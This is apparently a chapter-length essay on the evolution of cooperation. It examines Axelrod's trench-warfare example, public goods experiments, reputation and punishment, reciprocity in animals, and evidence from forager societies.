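The best reply is that Gelman is talking about individual soldiers and Axelrod about battalions. A soldier who fires takes the whole risk of giving away his position, while everyone in his unit shares the benefit of a weaker enemy. Suppose that he loses 1 point by firing and the battalion gains 50 points in total. Divided among a thousand men, that gain is 0.05 points each, so firing leaves him worse off and the battalion better off. Axelrod can treat the battalion as a single player because it had ways of controlling its men. But then it was mainly the officers who faced the dilemma, and we learn less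 from the story about how cooperation arises among ordinary people looking after themselves.

Soldiers also behaved as if somebody on the other side might gain by firing, since otherwise they would hardly have needed to show off their marksmanship. This may have been the gunners, who were much harder to hit than the infantry. Infantrymen gave gunners delicacies and asked them not to start trouble. It may also have been elite units. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, report Ashworth's finding that truces arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units. Both facts suggest something like Chung's version of Hobbes, in which mostly peaceable people have to work out whom they are facing.

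Northcott and Alexandrova examine Axelrod's trench warfare case most thoroughly. Ashworth estimates that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and the model doesn't explain why there were none the rest of the time. Breaches were common, though two tit for tat players should never breach a truce. Seiyama (2018) raises the same difficulty in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*. Soldiers also often retaliated three for one rather than one for one, as tit for tat would require.

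The theory can explain some of this. We should expect breaches once players make mistakes. Harsher retaliation departs from tit for tat but still fits the logic of repetition. With the standard payoffs, answering one defection with three sustains cooperation whenever w is at least 0.54, while tit for tat needs 0.67. The absence of truces in some sectors is harder to explain. A repeated dilemma allows both truce and war, so finding both doesn't refute it, but we can't use it to tell which sectors would be quiet. For that we can use Ashworth's history of the different units.

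Binmore objects that the soldiers didn't start out nice. Axelrod traces the start of their restraint to late 1914, when both sides fetched their rations at the same hour after dark and heavy rain sometimes made fighting almost impossible for everyone. Shared pauses like these can get two tit for tat players out of mutual defection. If something stops both of them for a round, each then copies the other's quiet round, and the peace can last. If only one of them stops, they take turns defecting. So tit for tat can explain why a shared pause continued after the rain stopped. But Binmore is right that it can't explain why battalions that had just been through months of slaughter were ready to copy restraint at all.

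The truces may also have changed the game the soldiers were playing. A British officer recalled that after a German salvo interrupted a friendly spell, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet, apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod concludes that long restraint had made the two sides care about each other. If regret at firing on men they had come to like made the payoff for attacking during a truce (T) lower than the payoff for mutual restraint (R), the soldiers' prisoner's dilemma had become a stag hunt.

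In the memoir *A Passion for Cooperation* (2023), Axelrod describes the trench example as an illustration picked from a huge number of possible historical events, and says he didn't expect it to convince anyone, although many readers found it compelling. But Northcott and Alexandrova found few other detailed applications of the prisoner's dilemma to real events, which leaves step 3 with little historical support of this kind.

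Units that were leaving a sector for good would make a better test. If Axelrod is right about the payoffs, they had more reason to open fire on their last night than on earlier ones, unless they had come to care about the enemy or worried about the men replacing them. If Gelman is right, they had no more reason to shoot that night than on any other.

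## From pairs to large groups: reputation and punishment

Axelrod could treat a battalion in the trenches as one player because its officers controlled its thousand men. Many groups have nobody with that control. Every household in a low-lying village wants a flood wall but would rather leave the digging to the others. According to step 4 of the account, what works for Ann and Ben also works for the village.

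### The public goods game

Economists study this problem with the *public goods game*. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* uses a common version in which four players each start with 20 units of money and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whatever each put in. The table gives Ann's payoff when each player contributes either all 20 units or nothing.

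| Others who contribute | Ann contributes | Ann keeps her money |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

Each unit Ann contributes brings only 0.4 units back to her, so she is always 12 units better off keeping all 20. But each player gets 32 units if everyone contributes and only 20 if nobody does. This is a prisoner's dilemma with four players, and a player who keeps the money is called a *free rider*.

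Some group problems are easier, such as those the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in which everyone gets a fixed benefit once enough members contribute. Suppose a wall needs three of four neighbours to dig, each digger loses 12 points, and all four gain 20 if the wall is finished. If exactly two others are digging, the wall depends on Ann, and she comes out 8 points ahead by joining. But in a village of 500 that needs 300 diggers, her help will seldom decide the outcome. Even if each of the others turns up with a probability of 0.6, the chance that exactly 299 of them do is less than 4 per cent, so she does better to stay at home.

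### Why withdrawing cooperation is a blunt weapon

Suppose Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan play the public goods game repeatedly, and Dan stops contributing. Ann can retaliate only by stopping too. Dan then loses 8 units, but so do Ben and Carol, who may now retaliate against her. In a group of a hundred with the same multiplier, her retaliation would take only 0.32 units from Dan, and the same amount from each of 98 people who had done nothing wrong.

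Cooperation can break down even if nobody means to punish anyone. In a survey of these experiments, Gächter describes most people as "conditional cooperators", who are willing to contribute if others do. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol each contribute 20 in the first round and then the average of what the other three gave in the previous round, while Dan always gives nothing. Ann, Ben and Carol's contributions each fall to 13.3 in the second round, 8.9 in the third, and below 1 by the ninth.

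Larger groups are also more likely to contain a habitual free rider. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* predicted, based on earlier work, that about a quarter of its student participants would be habitual free riders. At that rate, about a third of groups of four would have no free riders, compared with only 6 per cent of groups of ten.

A group can still sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. Suppose everyone plays grim trigger, contributing until someone else stops and never again after that. In the group of four, a free rider gets 44 once and 20 a round after that, while a contributor gets 32 a round, so Ann keeps contributing if w is at least 12/24, or 1/2. The table gives this minimum w for other group sizes and shows two other things that change as a group grows.

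| Group size | Lowest w that sustains cooperation if nobody slips | Chance of a round without a slip, if each member slips 1% of the time | Reciprocators needed in the population at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 98% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 96% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 90% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 37% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.004% | 99.8% |

The second column hardly changes for groups larger than ten. This supports *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, which argues that cooperation is feasible at any scale and that the real problem is which of many equilibria a society ends up in. The other two columns show why feasibility isn't enough.

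The first difficulty is accidental defection. In a group of a thousand, someone defects by mistake in almost every round, so cooperation ends at once if members stop cooperating at the first defection. A group of a hundred could ignore up to four defections a round, which would cover the mistakes in more than 99 per cent of rounds. But a deliberate free rider would then raise the chance of a breakdown only from 0.3 to 1.8 per cent. She gains nearly 20 units by free riding and loses 12 units in each round of a breakdown, so the breakdown would have to last more than a hundred rounds to deter her.

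*Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* examines a cleverer rule. Members contribute if everyone did the same thing in the last round, whether contributing or free riding, and otherwise keep their money. With two players, this is win-stay, lose-shift. A larger group also recovers from a slip after one round in which everybody defects, so the share of rounds in which members try to cooperate is about equal to the chance that nobody slips in a round. That chance falls as the group grows, so the rule works well for ten people but is nearly useless for a thousand.

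The last column covers how cooperation starts when groups form at random and everyone except the reciprocators always defects. In a group of four, a reciprocator loses 12 units in the first round if any of the other three is a defector, and gains 96 over the whole relationship if all three are reciprocators. If x is the reciprocators' share of the population, they do better than defectors when x³ exceeds 1/9, so they must make up nearly half the population. More tolerant reciprocators can cooperate in mixed groups, but the defectors in those groups then benefit from their cooperation without contributing.

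Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached a similar result in 1988 with a model of groups playing a repeated dilemma with many players. They concluded that reciprocity is "likely to evolve only when reciprocating groups are quite small", a sentence that the blog post *The role of reciprocity* (2012) quotes in order to dispute it. Later simulations mostly agree with Boyd and Richerson. In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, small groups behave much like pairs, but in large ones generous strategies become unstable and selfishness takes over. (There are exceptions. In some models of finite populations, where luck matters, larger groups can make it easier for reciprocators to replace defectors.)

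The blog post objects that people don't practise reciprocity with a whole group. They deal separately with friends, neighbours and colleagues, and these overlapping networks cover the whole society. This is a fair description of most everyday help, so a large society can contain a great deal of cooperation without solving the public goods game. But the villagers can't build a flood wall by exchanging favours in pairs, since the wall protects Dan whether or not he helped. Step 4 is therefore false for tit for tat on its own, though it may still be true if people can act against Dan without hurting everybody else.

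### Reputation

When Dan skips the digging, Ann can keep digging but refuse to help him mend his roof, so that only Dan suffers. In 2002 Manfred Milinski and two colleagues had groups of six students alternate between a public goods game and a game in which they could give money to one another. Free riders received less from the others, and contributions to the public good stayed high as long as the two games alternated.

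*Indirect reciprocity* means treating people according to how they have treated others. Nowak and Sigmund's best-known model of it, from 1998, uses *image scoring*. In each round, one player can give another a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. A player's score rises by one point for helping and falls by one for refusing, and players help those whose score is high enough. The same two players rarely meet again, so players can't expect help in return from those they help. Cooperation evolved anyway, though with mutation it rose and fell in cycles like those of direct reciprocity.

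How much do people have to know about one another for this to work? Suppose everyone helps strangers and people known to be helpful, but refuses known defectors. Let q be the chance that a player knows the other's record. A helper receives b and pays c each time round. A defector pays nothing but receives help only when the record is unknown, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Helping is better if

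b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b.

If help costs 1 and is worth 4, people have to know the records of more than a quarter of those they meet.

This calculation assumes that people are willing to refuse defectors, but image scoring gives them a reason to help defectors instead. If Ben is a known cheat and Ann refuses to help him, her own score falls, and Carol may then refuse to help her. Ann saves 1 by refusing Ben but risks losing help worth 4, so she does better to help him. If everyone reasons this way, Ben keeps getting help even though he cheats.

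Sugden had proposed a better rule in 1986, based on *standing*. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone in good standing.

| What Ann does | Her image score | Her standing, if it was good |
|---|---|---|
| Helps someone in good standing | Rises | Stays good |
| Refuses someone in good standing | Falls | Becomes bad |
| Helps someone in bad standing | Rises | Stays good |
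| Refuses someone in bad standing | Falls | Stays good |

The important difference is in the last row. Under standing, Ann can refuse a cheat without harming her reputation. So can the players Sigmund calls "discriminating", as opposed to good or bad, in *The Social Life of Automata*. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked all 4,096 combinations of a simple rule for judging people with a simple rule for acting on the judgement. Eight kept cooperation high and stable, and all eight excuse a justified refusal.

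Standing requires much more information than image scoring. To judge Ann, Carol must know that Ann refused Ben and that Ben was in bad standing at the time, which depends on whom he had refused and what their standing was. Gossip has to spread all of this quickly enough to reach Ben's next partner and accurately enough that people agree. If Carol hasn't heard about Ben's cheating, she thinks Ann refused a man in good standing, so she refuses Ann. Somebody who thinks well of Ann then holds this against Carol. In 2018 Hilbe and colleagues simulated the eight successful rules with players who formed their own opinions from incomplete and sometimes mistaken observations. Such disagreements spread, and most of the rules could no longer sustain much cooperation.

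People may not apply standing at all. In 2001 Milinski and others gave students the information they needed to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one, but the students' choices fitted image scoring better. Perhaps standing required them to keep too much in mind. A shared verdict is easier to use than each person's own memory, and courts and record-keepers can supply one when gossip doesn't produce one.

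Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, doubt that indirect reciprocity explains complex societies, because most formal models don't support it. They still call some version of it perhaps the most plausible alternative to their own theory, and ask why humans can exploit it so much more than other animals. One answer they mention, from the anthropologist Eric Smith, is language. A chimpanzee that misses a fight can't be told about it later. Models also tend to separate reputation from direct experience. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, points out that many models of reputation assume groups so large that partners hardly ever meet twice. But in a village, Ann knows Dan both by what he has done to her and by what people say about him.

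### Enforcement by a whole community

In 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori asked how much a community could cooperate without gossip. In his model, people meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma and know only what has happened to them. They cooperate until somebody defects against them, and from then on they defect against everybody. Kandori proved that this can be an equilibrium, because defection spreads from person to person until it reaches the one who started it.

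With the standard payoffs and a thousand people, the number of defectors roughly doubles in each of the early rounds, and nearly everyone is defecting after about thirteen. Until then, the first defector gets 5 points from almost every partner, so w must be at least about 0.93 to make cheating unprofitable, compared with 0.5 for a pair using grim trigger. People who have been cheated must also be willing to defect against later partners, but they may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse. Kandori needs further conditions on the payoffs to rule this out.

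One accident can destroy the whole arrangement, as it can between two grim trigger players. If a thousand people each slip 1 per cent of the time, there are about ten accidents a round. Such an unforgiving rule can do badly even without accidents. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, reports that grim trigger came 52nd of the 62 entries in the second tournament, the worst result of the 39 nice programs.

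Kandori's other result is more encouraging. If everyone carries a label, such as "good" or "cheat", that partners can see and that changes according to a fixed rule, a community of any size can sustain almost any outcome that two patient players could. The labels show each person's standing, so nobody needs to know a stranger's whole history. The result assumes, however, that someone keeps the labels accurate.

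Binmore has a smaller example of enforcement by people who weren't the victims. Three players are alive at any time, and a new player replaces anyone who dies. In each period two of them, chosen at random, play the prisoner's dilemma while the third watches. By long-established custom everyone cooperates, and if anyone defects, their next partner defects against them, whoever that is. Adam, Eve and Ichabod are playing when Ichabod dies and Olive replaces him. Adam has never met Olive and owes her nothing. If the two were alone, each might begin by testing whether the other could be exploited. But Eve is watching, and she will defect against Adam if he cheats Olive.

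Binmore uses this to explain why people raised in a settled community are considerate to its other members from the first meeting. Tit for tat would give the wrong explanation, because it leaves punishment to the person who was cheated. The example also shows that this consideration does not extend to outsiders, since Eve enforces the custom among insiders and nothing in it protects an outsider from all three.

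### Paying to punish

Players can also fine a free rider directly. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), players learned what each member of their group had contributed and could then pay to reduce another's earnings. Without this option, between 53 and 75 per cent of players contributed nothing in the last round. When players could punish, they punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further a contribution fell below the group's standard.

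In the two economists' most famous experiment, published in *Nature* in 2002, 240 students played in groups of four, with the payoffs in the first table. They played six rounds with punishment and six without. The groups changed after every round so that no two people met twice in the same six rounds. Each unit a player spent on punishment took 3 units from the person punished.

A player who cared only about money would never punish here, because any improvement in the free rider's behaviour would benefit only other people. Yet 84 per cent of the students punished at least once, and 34 per cent did so more than five times. In the last round with punishment, 39 per cent contributed everything and 78 per cent contributed at least 15 of their 20 units, whereas 59 per cent contributed nothing in the last round without it. Fehr and Gächter called this *altruistic punishment* and attributed it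 to anger, because the students said they would be angry with free riders and would expect others to be angry if they free rode themselves.

This is strong evidence that people punish when they gain nothing by it, and that the threat of punishment works even among strangers. It is weaker evidence about why they punish, because people who spend their lives among neighbours they will meet again may get angry in a laboratory out of habit.

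### Who pays for the punishment?

Punishment creates a second public goods problem. Suppose that Dan free rides and Ann, Ben and Carol each spend 2 units to punish him. He loses 18 units and ends with 26, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. The others each end with 22, but Carol would end with 24 if she left the punishing to Ann and Ben. This is *second-order free riding*. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that contributors who don't punish can exploit those who do. Selection should then favour Carol's behaviour until nobody punishes free riders.

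Henrich and Boyd offer one of several answers, which is that people tend to copy what most others do. If punishment works, few people free ride and even fewer fail to punish those who do. Each further level of punishment, aimed at those who failed to punish at the level below, is therefore needed less often, and people gain less by shirking it. At some level, even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs that gain.

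*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) explains such punishment by competition between groups. Contributing costs Ann 12 units in every round, however many others contribute, but punishing costs her something only when someone free rides. If other players free ride 1 per cent of the time and she spends 2 units on each offence, punishment costs her about 0.06 units a round in a group of four. Groups with punishers cooperate more and tend to outcompete other groups. That advantage can offset the very small cost of punishing, but not the 12 units a round that contributing costs.

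Others think punishment can evolve without competition between groups. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) simulated individuals who punished only some of the time, belonged to several overlapping groups, and could respond to punishment by starting to contribute. Punishment evolved because it benefited the punisher, who recovered some of the loss from punishing through the free rider's later contributions. This depends largely on the free rider staying in the group, which seems a reasonable assumption for people who live together but doesn't fit the strangers in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

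The 2024 study *Super-additive cooperation* complicates the case for both reciprocity and competition between groups. Its simulated individuals live in groups of 24 and interact repeatedly in pairs. Reciprocity spread and lasted under many conditions when strategies could vary in only two ways, but when they could vary in three or four, it often spread and never lasted. Competition between groups alone didn't reliably produce cooperation either, because the groups soon became too similar for selection between them to work. The two together produced a good deal of cooperation, much of it only between members of the same group.

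Punishers are less vulnerable to second-order free riders when they wait for others to join them. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), punishers first signal that they are willing and go ahead only if enough others signal too. Acting together also reduces the burden on each punisher. A free rider in a group of a hundred gains 19.7 units, and it takes 6.6 units of punishment to cancel that gain. This would be a heavy burden for one punisher, but shared among the other 99 members it comes to 0.07 units each. Coordinated punishment becomes more effective as the group grows, unlike withdrawing cooperation, which becomes less effective.

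Coordinating punishment is difficult in practice because everyone has to agree on the target. A 2025 experiment, *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, used groups of ten in which no single member could punish a free rider hard enough to matter, so members had to write to each other and act together. In pilot runs with groups of five, most groups had no defector and hardly punished anyone. Groups of ten nearly always had defectors, as one would expect if larger groups need punishment more.

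Refusing to help free riders is a simpler way to avoid the problem. Ann saves herself effort when she refuses to mend Dan's roof, so she has no reason to leave the refusing to others. Karthik Panchanathan and Boyd showed in 2004 that cooperation in a public goods game can be stable if people help only those in good standing and free riders lose that standing. This seems the best answer for a village where people regularly need help and know each other's business, but elsewhere somebody has to bear the burden of punishing free riders.

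Experiments also suggest that fewer people leave punishment to others than the theory assumes. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* reports that people who habitually give nothing to the common pot still pay to punish others, so the motive to punish isn't simply a willingness to contribute.

### Punishment can enforce anything

In 1992 Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise cooperation, or any other behaviour, in large groups. Suppose everyone punishes both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish rule-breakers. If obeying loses a person 12 units and being punished for disobeying loses them 18, each person does best to obey. This holds whether the rule requires people to build a flood wall, undergo a painful initiation or avoid a harmless food.

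*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tested this with groups of four in an altered public goods game, where contributing lowered the earnings of both the contributor and the group. Players contributed more when they could punish each other, which made their group poorer. In a second experiment, most people judged that *not* contributing was socially inappropriate, even in this game. They seem to have applied a rule that serves them well elsewhere to a game where it did harm.

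This result limits step 4 in the same way that the folk theorem limited step 1. Punishment can explain why a large group keeps to a custom, but it gives no reason to expect the custom to be useful. Boyd and Richerson's usual remedy is competition between groups, in which groups with useful customs grow or attract imitators. This competition can remove a custom only if the custom is harmful enough to make its group lose.

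Players sometimes punish contributors as well as free riders. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, in fixed groups of four for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In Boston and Nottingham, people punished mainly those who had given less than the punisher. In Muscat and Athens, they also often punished people who had given as much as the punisher or more. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 of 20 units in Athens to 18 in Boston.

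Some of this *antisocial punishment* looks like revenge by free riders on the people they suspected of fining them. It was more common in countries where people trusted the law less and were less likely to disapprove of dodging taxes or fares. This matters for the order of steps 4 and 5, because if punishment between equals works best where the law already works, it is a doubtful explanation of how law began. But results from students in modern cities are weak evidence about people who had never had law.

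### Whether a group gains by punishing

Contributions usually rise when players can punish, but earnings often don't, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. Engelmann and Nikiforakis list five experiments in which groups often earned less with punishment than without it. The losses shrink as a game goes on, because people contribute more and need less punishing. In a 2008 study, Gächter and two colleagues kept groups together for 50 rounds, and the groups with punishment ended up cooperating more and earning more than those without it.

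Their players couldn't easily retaliate against whoever had punished them, but people who live together for a long time usually can. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also ran long games, and in some of them players could retaliate in almost any way they liked. Punishment again raised earnings when retaliation was impossible, but when it was possible, earnings didn't improve over time compared with groups that had no punishment. The 50-round game is therefore a good guide to what punishment can do among people who accept it, but feuds can cancel the gains.

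Individuals who punish may do badly even when punishment makes others cooperate. In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues gave pairs of players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a third choice, paying to harm the other player. People cooperated more than in the ordinary game but earned no more on average, and those who earned the most punished the least, answering defection with defection instead. In a pair, defecting in return harms only the player who defected, so costly punishment adds much less than it does in a group.

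Talk can sometimes sustain cooperation as punishment does, but at no cost. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a short message appealing to players' goodwill kept cooperation high over many rounds of a public goods game without any punishment. This makes sense if most people are conditional cooperators, because the message gives each of them a reason to expect the others to contribute. It would do little to sway Dan if he doesn't care what the others expect.

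There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala reviewed the anthropological record and found few cases of individuals punishing on their own at great loss to themselves, as students do in these experiments. People in small societies more often gossip about, mock or shun an offender, or act together once they have agreed that someone is at fault, as Turkana herders in East Africa do with men who show cowardice on a raid. Each person loses little by these methods, which fits models of reputation and coordinated punishment much better than the idea that angry individuals punish alone.

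A group could also pay someone to punish, which would solve the second-order problem. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) tested such payments in a set of experiments. In the first, with 950 people, one player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second. In some conditions, a third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first, whether or not the first had shared, and in some of those the third player earned a bonus for doing so. Paying the punishers undermined cooperation. If only people who keep the money are fined $10, they end up with $10, the same as if they had shared. But a punisher who earns a bonus from every fine has a reason to fine people who share as well, and someone who expects a fine either way is $10 better off keeping the money.

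## What foragers, other animals and cross-cultural experiments show

Reputation and punishment can keep a large group cooperating in a model or a laboratory, but they may have played little part in human history. Steps 2 to 4 of the account include the historical claim that people who kept meeting came to return each other's help, and that cooperation in larger groups grew out of this. According to three rival explanations, human cooperation arose mainly from other causes.

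### The rivals

Hamilton's theory of *kin selection* predicts that individuals help their relatives. Relatedness, r, is roughly the share of genes two individuals have in common by recent descent, which is 1/8 for first cousins. Selection favours a helpful act if r times the relative's gain is greater than the helper's loss. It therefore favours feeding a hungry first cousin only if the cousin gains more than eight times what the giver loses.

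In a theory published in 2012, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and four colleagues give priority to *interdependence*. They propose that early humans came to depend on foraging together, so each had a stake in keeping good partners alive and well. Suppose Ann needs Ben for next month's hunt, and each point he gains is worth k points to her. With the standard payoffs, she gets 3 + 3k if both cooperate and 5 if she exploits him. If k is above 2/3, she does better by cooperating with a cooperative partner than by exploiting him, even in a single round.

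Boyd, Richerson and Henrich stress *cultural group selection*, in which customs spread through competition between groups. Newcomers tend to adopt local customs, so neighbouring groups can keep different customs even when marriage and migration have made them genetically alike. Groups whose customs support cooperation then win wars, attract migrants or find imitators, and their customs spread.

| Explanation | Whom people should mainly help | Where else in nature we should find similar cooperation |
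|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Partners who return help | Wherever the same animals keep meeting |
| Kin selection | Relatives | Wherever close relatives live together |
| Interdependence | Partners they can't easily do without | Wherever animals need particular partners |
| Cultural group selection | Members of their own group, as its customs require | Hardly anywhere, because few species have much culture |

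These explanations can all be partly true. The blog post *New paper* (2023) points out that animals with shared interests can easily start returning each other's help, and that partners who return help come to depend on each other. So when relatives or close companions help each other, we can't assume the help is unconditional.

### Reciprocity in other animals

In 2009 the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock reviewed cooperation between unrelated animals and found little firm evidence of reciprocity. Many animals live for years among the same companions, so reciprocity would be common if repeated interaction were enough to produce it. Clutton-Brock thought that simpler explanations covered most cases. Both animals may gain at once, one may force the other to help, or an animal may help a companion whose selfish behaviour is useful to it. For example, a groupmate that watches for predators to protect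 itself also gives everyone else warning. Biologists call this last case *pseudo-reciprocity*, a form of interdependence.

These are hard to tell apart when small birds mob a predator. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, field experiments on pied flycatchers support the idea that birds help neighbours that have joined their mobs before. But parents with a nest nearby often start the mobbing, and birds that join later run less risk and are more likely to drive the predator away. Many of the joiners also belong to other species, so reciprocity could explain their help only if birds kept track of favours across species.

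The best-known evidence for reciprocity comes from vampire bats, which can starve after two or three nights without blood. A bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. Wilkinson's *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (1984) reported that sharing among wild bats depended equally on how closely they were related and on how much opportunity they had to repay each other. Carter and Wilkinson's *Food sharing in vampire bats* (2013) found that 64 per cent of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, compared with the 67 per cent expected if the bats had ignored kinship. Help received predicted donations better than relatedness did.

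Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, watched these relationships form. They caught 27 adult females at two sites far apart in Panama and put strangers together. Over 15 months they repeatedly kept a bat from feeding and then recorded which others fed it. New grooming developed in 78 per cent of the possible relationships between these adults, but new food sharing in only 16 per cent. Before bat B first fed bat A, A had usually been grooming B increasingly often, and the increase stopped after that first meal. Thirteen pairs of former strangers fed each other in both directions, compared with about five expected by chance.

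Grooming takes little effort, so a bat can use it to find out whether a stranger responds before risking a meal. This would make it easier for reciprocity to start among defectors, because the first cooperative move could be very small. However, the experiment doesn't show that bats stop feeding a partner who fails to repay. To test this, Carter and colleagues propose preventing particular pairs from repaying each other and seeing whether help declines. Until someone runs that test, it remains possible that bats feed certain companions because they need them alive.

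Some reciprocity may be too slow for most studies to catch. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 years of observations of superb starlings in Kenya. These birds live in groups with an average relatedness of only 0.08, and many help to feed and defend other birds' chicks. They also switch between breeding and helping, so a bird can later help one that once helped it. The researchers observed this in 142 of the 528 pairs where they could have seen it, with an average gap of 272 days. Birds in these pairs helped at about 2.7 times the rate of others, even after the researchers allowed for kinship. Helpers also favoured relatives, so kin selection and reciprocity seem to operate in the same flocks. As with the bats, nobody tested what happens when a partner is made to stop helping.

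Part of the dispute is about how to define reciprocity. Carter (2014) argues in *The reciprocity controversy* that reciprocity seems rare in animals mainly because biologists have changed what they mean by it. A bat that favours old companions who have generally been helpful counts as a reciprocator under a loose definition, but not under one that requires it to answer each refusal with a refusal.

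Even on a loose definition, the animal evidence fits poorly with step 3's example of sharing food. Great apes return grooming and support in fights, but Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023) note that they rarely exchange food for food. Repetition alone is therefore not enough to make food exchange common, even among animals that remember one another and return other favours.

Perhaps most animals seldom face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which case the rarity of reciprocity is little evidence for or against step 2. Or reciprocity may need something that other animals lack. ASU News' *Reciprocal cooperation is not just a game* describes research in which Sarah Mathew and Boyd suggest that this is third parties who help to settle disputes. When Ann and Ben each believe the other cheated first, they can ask a neighbour they both trust who was at fault, which bats can't do. If Mathew and Boyd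 are right, reciprocity between two people already depended on the community around them, so step 4 can't simply start with pairs and build up.

### Who lives in a forager camp

People lived by hunting and gathering for most of human history, so researchers look to recent foragers for clues about early cooperation. *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure* (Hill, Walker and colleagues, 2011) covers 5,067 people in 32 foraging societies. The average band had 28 adults. Adult brothers and sisters often lived together, and either sex might stay in the band they were born into or leave it, but most members of a band were genetically unrelated. Hill and colleagues concluded that kin selection couldn't explain the extensive cooperation within bands.

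Evidence from the Agta of the northern Philippines allows a larger role for kin selection. In *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, Dyble, Migliano and colleagues (2021) found that adults in the same camp had an average relatedness of 0.074, a little over half that of first cousins. The average across 34 forager populations was 0.080, compared with 0.34 in meerkats. At 0.074, kin selection favours helping a randomly chosen campmate only if the campmate gains more than 13 times what the helper loses.

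But this measure leaves out ties through marriage. Ann's brother-in-law shares no recent ancestors with her, but his children with her sister are Ann's nieces and nephews, so his welfare affects the survival of her genes. When Dyble and colleagues included these ties, an Agta adult was on average 15 per cent as closely related to a campmate's future child as to their own. Help then needs to benefit the campmate only about six and a half times as much as it harms the helper. The Agta also share most small items of food within clusters of closely related households, rather than helping at random.

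Kin selection can therefore explain a good part of everyday sharing, but many campmates are neither relatives nor in-laws. Reciprocity is an obvious candidate for explaining help between them. However, in the 11 Agta camps where Dyble and colleagues could measure turnover, about half the members changed between visits. This lowers w, the probability that a given pair will interact again, unless they are likely to meet in another camp.

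The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, also move often. In 2012 Coren Apicella and colleagues gave adults in 17 Hadza camps sticks of honey, which they could keep or contribute to a public goods game. Generous people tended to live with and have social ties to other generous people, and contributions differed more between camps than chance would predict. Reciprocity needs this sort of clustering to spread among defectors.

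A later study by Kristopher Smith, Apicella and others, published in 2018, followed Hadza people over several years as they changed camps. Camps still differed every year, but individuals didn't stay generous or selfish. Their contributions tended to resemble those of their current campmates. So the clusters seem to arise because people adjust to the camp they are in, rather than because reciprocators seek each other out. Conditional cooperation and local customs would each produce this pattern.

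### Hunts and raids with hundreds of people

Boyd and Richerson argue in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* that foragers often worked together in groups of hundreds. They therefore reject the *mismatch hypothesis*, which relies on many writers' assumption that early humans cooperated only in bands of 20 or 30. According to this hypothesis, reciprocity and kin selection could have shaped human psychology in those bands, and people today might help strangers because they still react as if they lived in one.

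Their evidence includes a site in eastern Colorado where hunters drove about 200 bison into a ravine some 8,500 years ago. Archaeologists estimate from the amount of meat that about 150 people took part. In 1771 a European traveller in northern Canada saw 350 to 600 people using a driveline, a row of markers that steers caribou towards waiting hunters.

Boyd and Richerson admit that they looked for cases of large-scale cooperation and didn't take a random sample. Some of the estimates also depend heavily on assumptions. The lengths of 43 ancient pronghorn corrals in Nevada imply an average of 143 builders, but only if the builders finished each corral in one 12-hour day. Fourteen people could have done the same work in a little over ten days, and pronghorn hunts often lasted more than two weeks.

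Even a hunt with hundreds of people was not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. If people who stayed at home got no meat, they had little to gain by free riding, and the hunters mainly had to agree on when and where to meet. The hunts are good evidence that foragers could organise on a large scale, but weaker evidence that they overcame a strong temptation to cheat.

War is a harder test because a man who hangs back in a battle with 300 fighters makes himself safer and hardly affects the result. In 2011 Mathew and Boyd reported on 88 raids by the Turkana, who are East African herders. The raiding parties had several hundred warriors, most of whom weren't related and didn't deal with one another from day to day. Some men deserted or held back, and their communities beat or fined them without a state's help. The rules of war also protected the whole Turkana population of about half a million,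 sometimes at the expense of smaller groups within it.

Cultural group selection predicts cooperation on this scale, while kinship and reciprocity between pairs do not. But the raids show only how the Turkana keep the custom going, not that it spread because groups without it lost. Raiders can also bring home cattle, so a warrior can benefit himself as well as his people.

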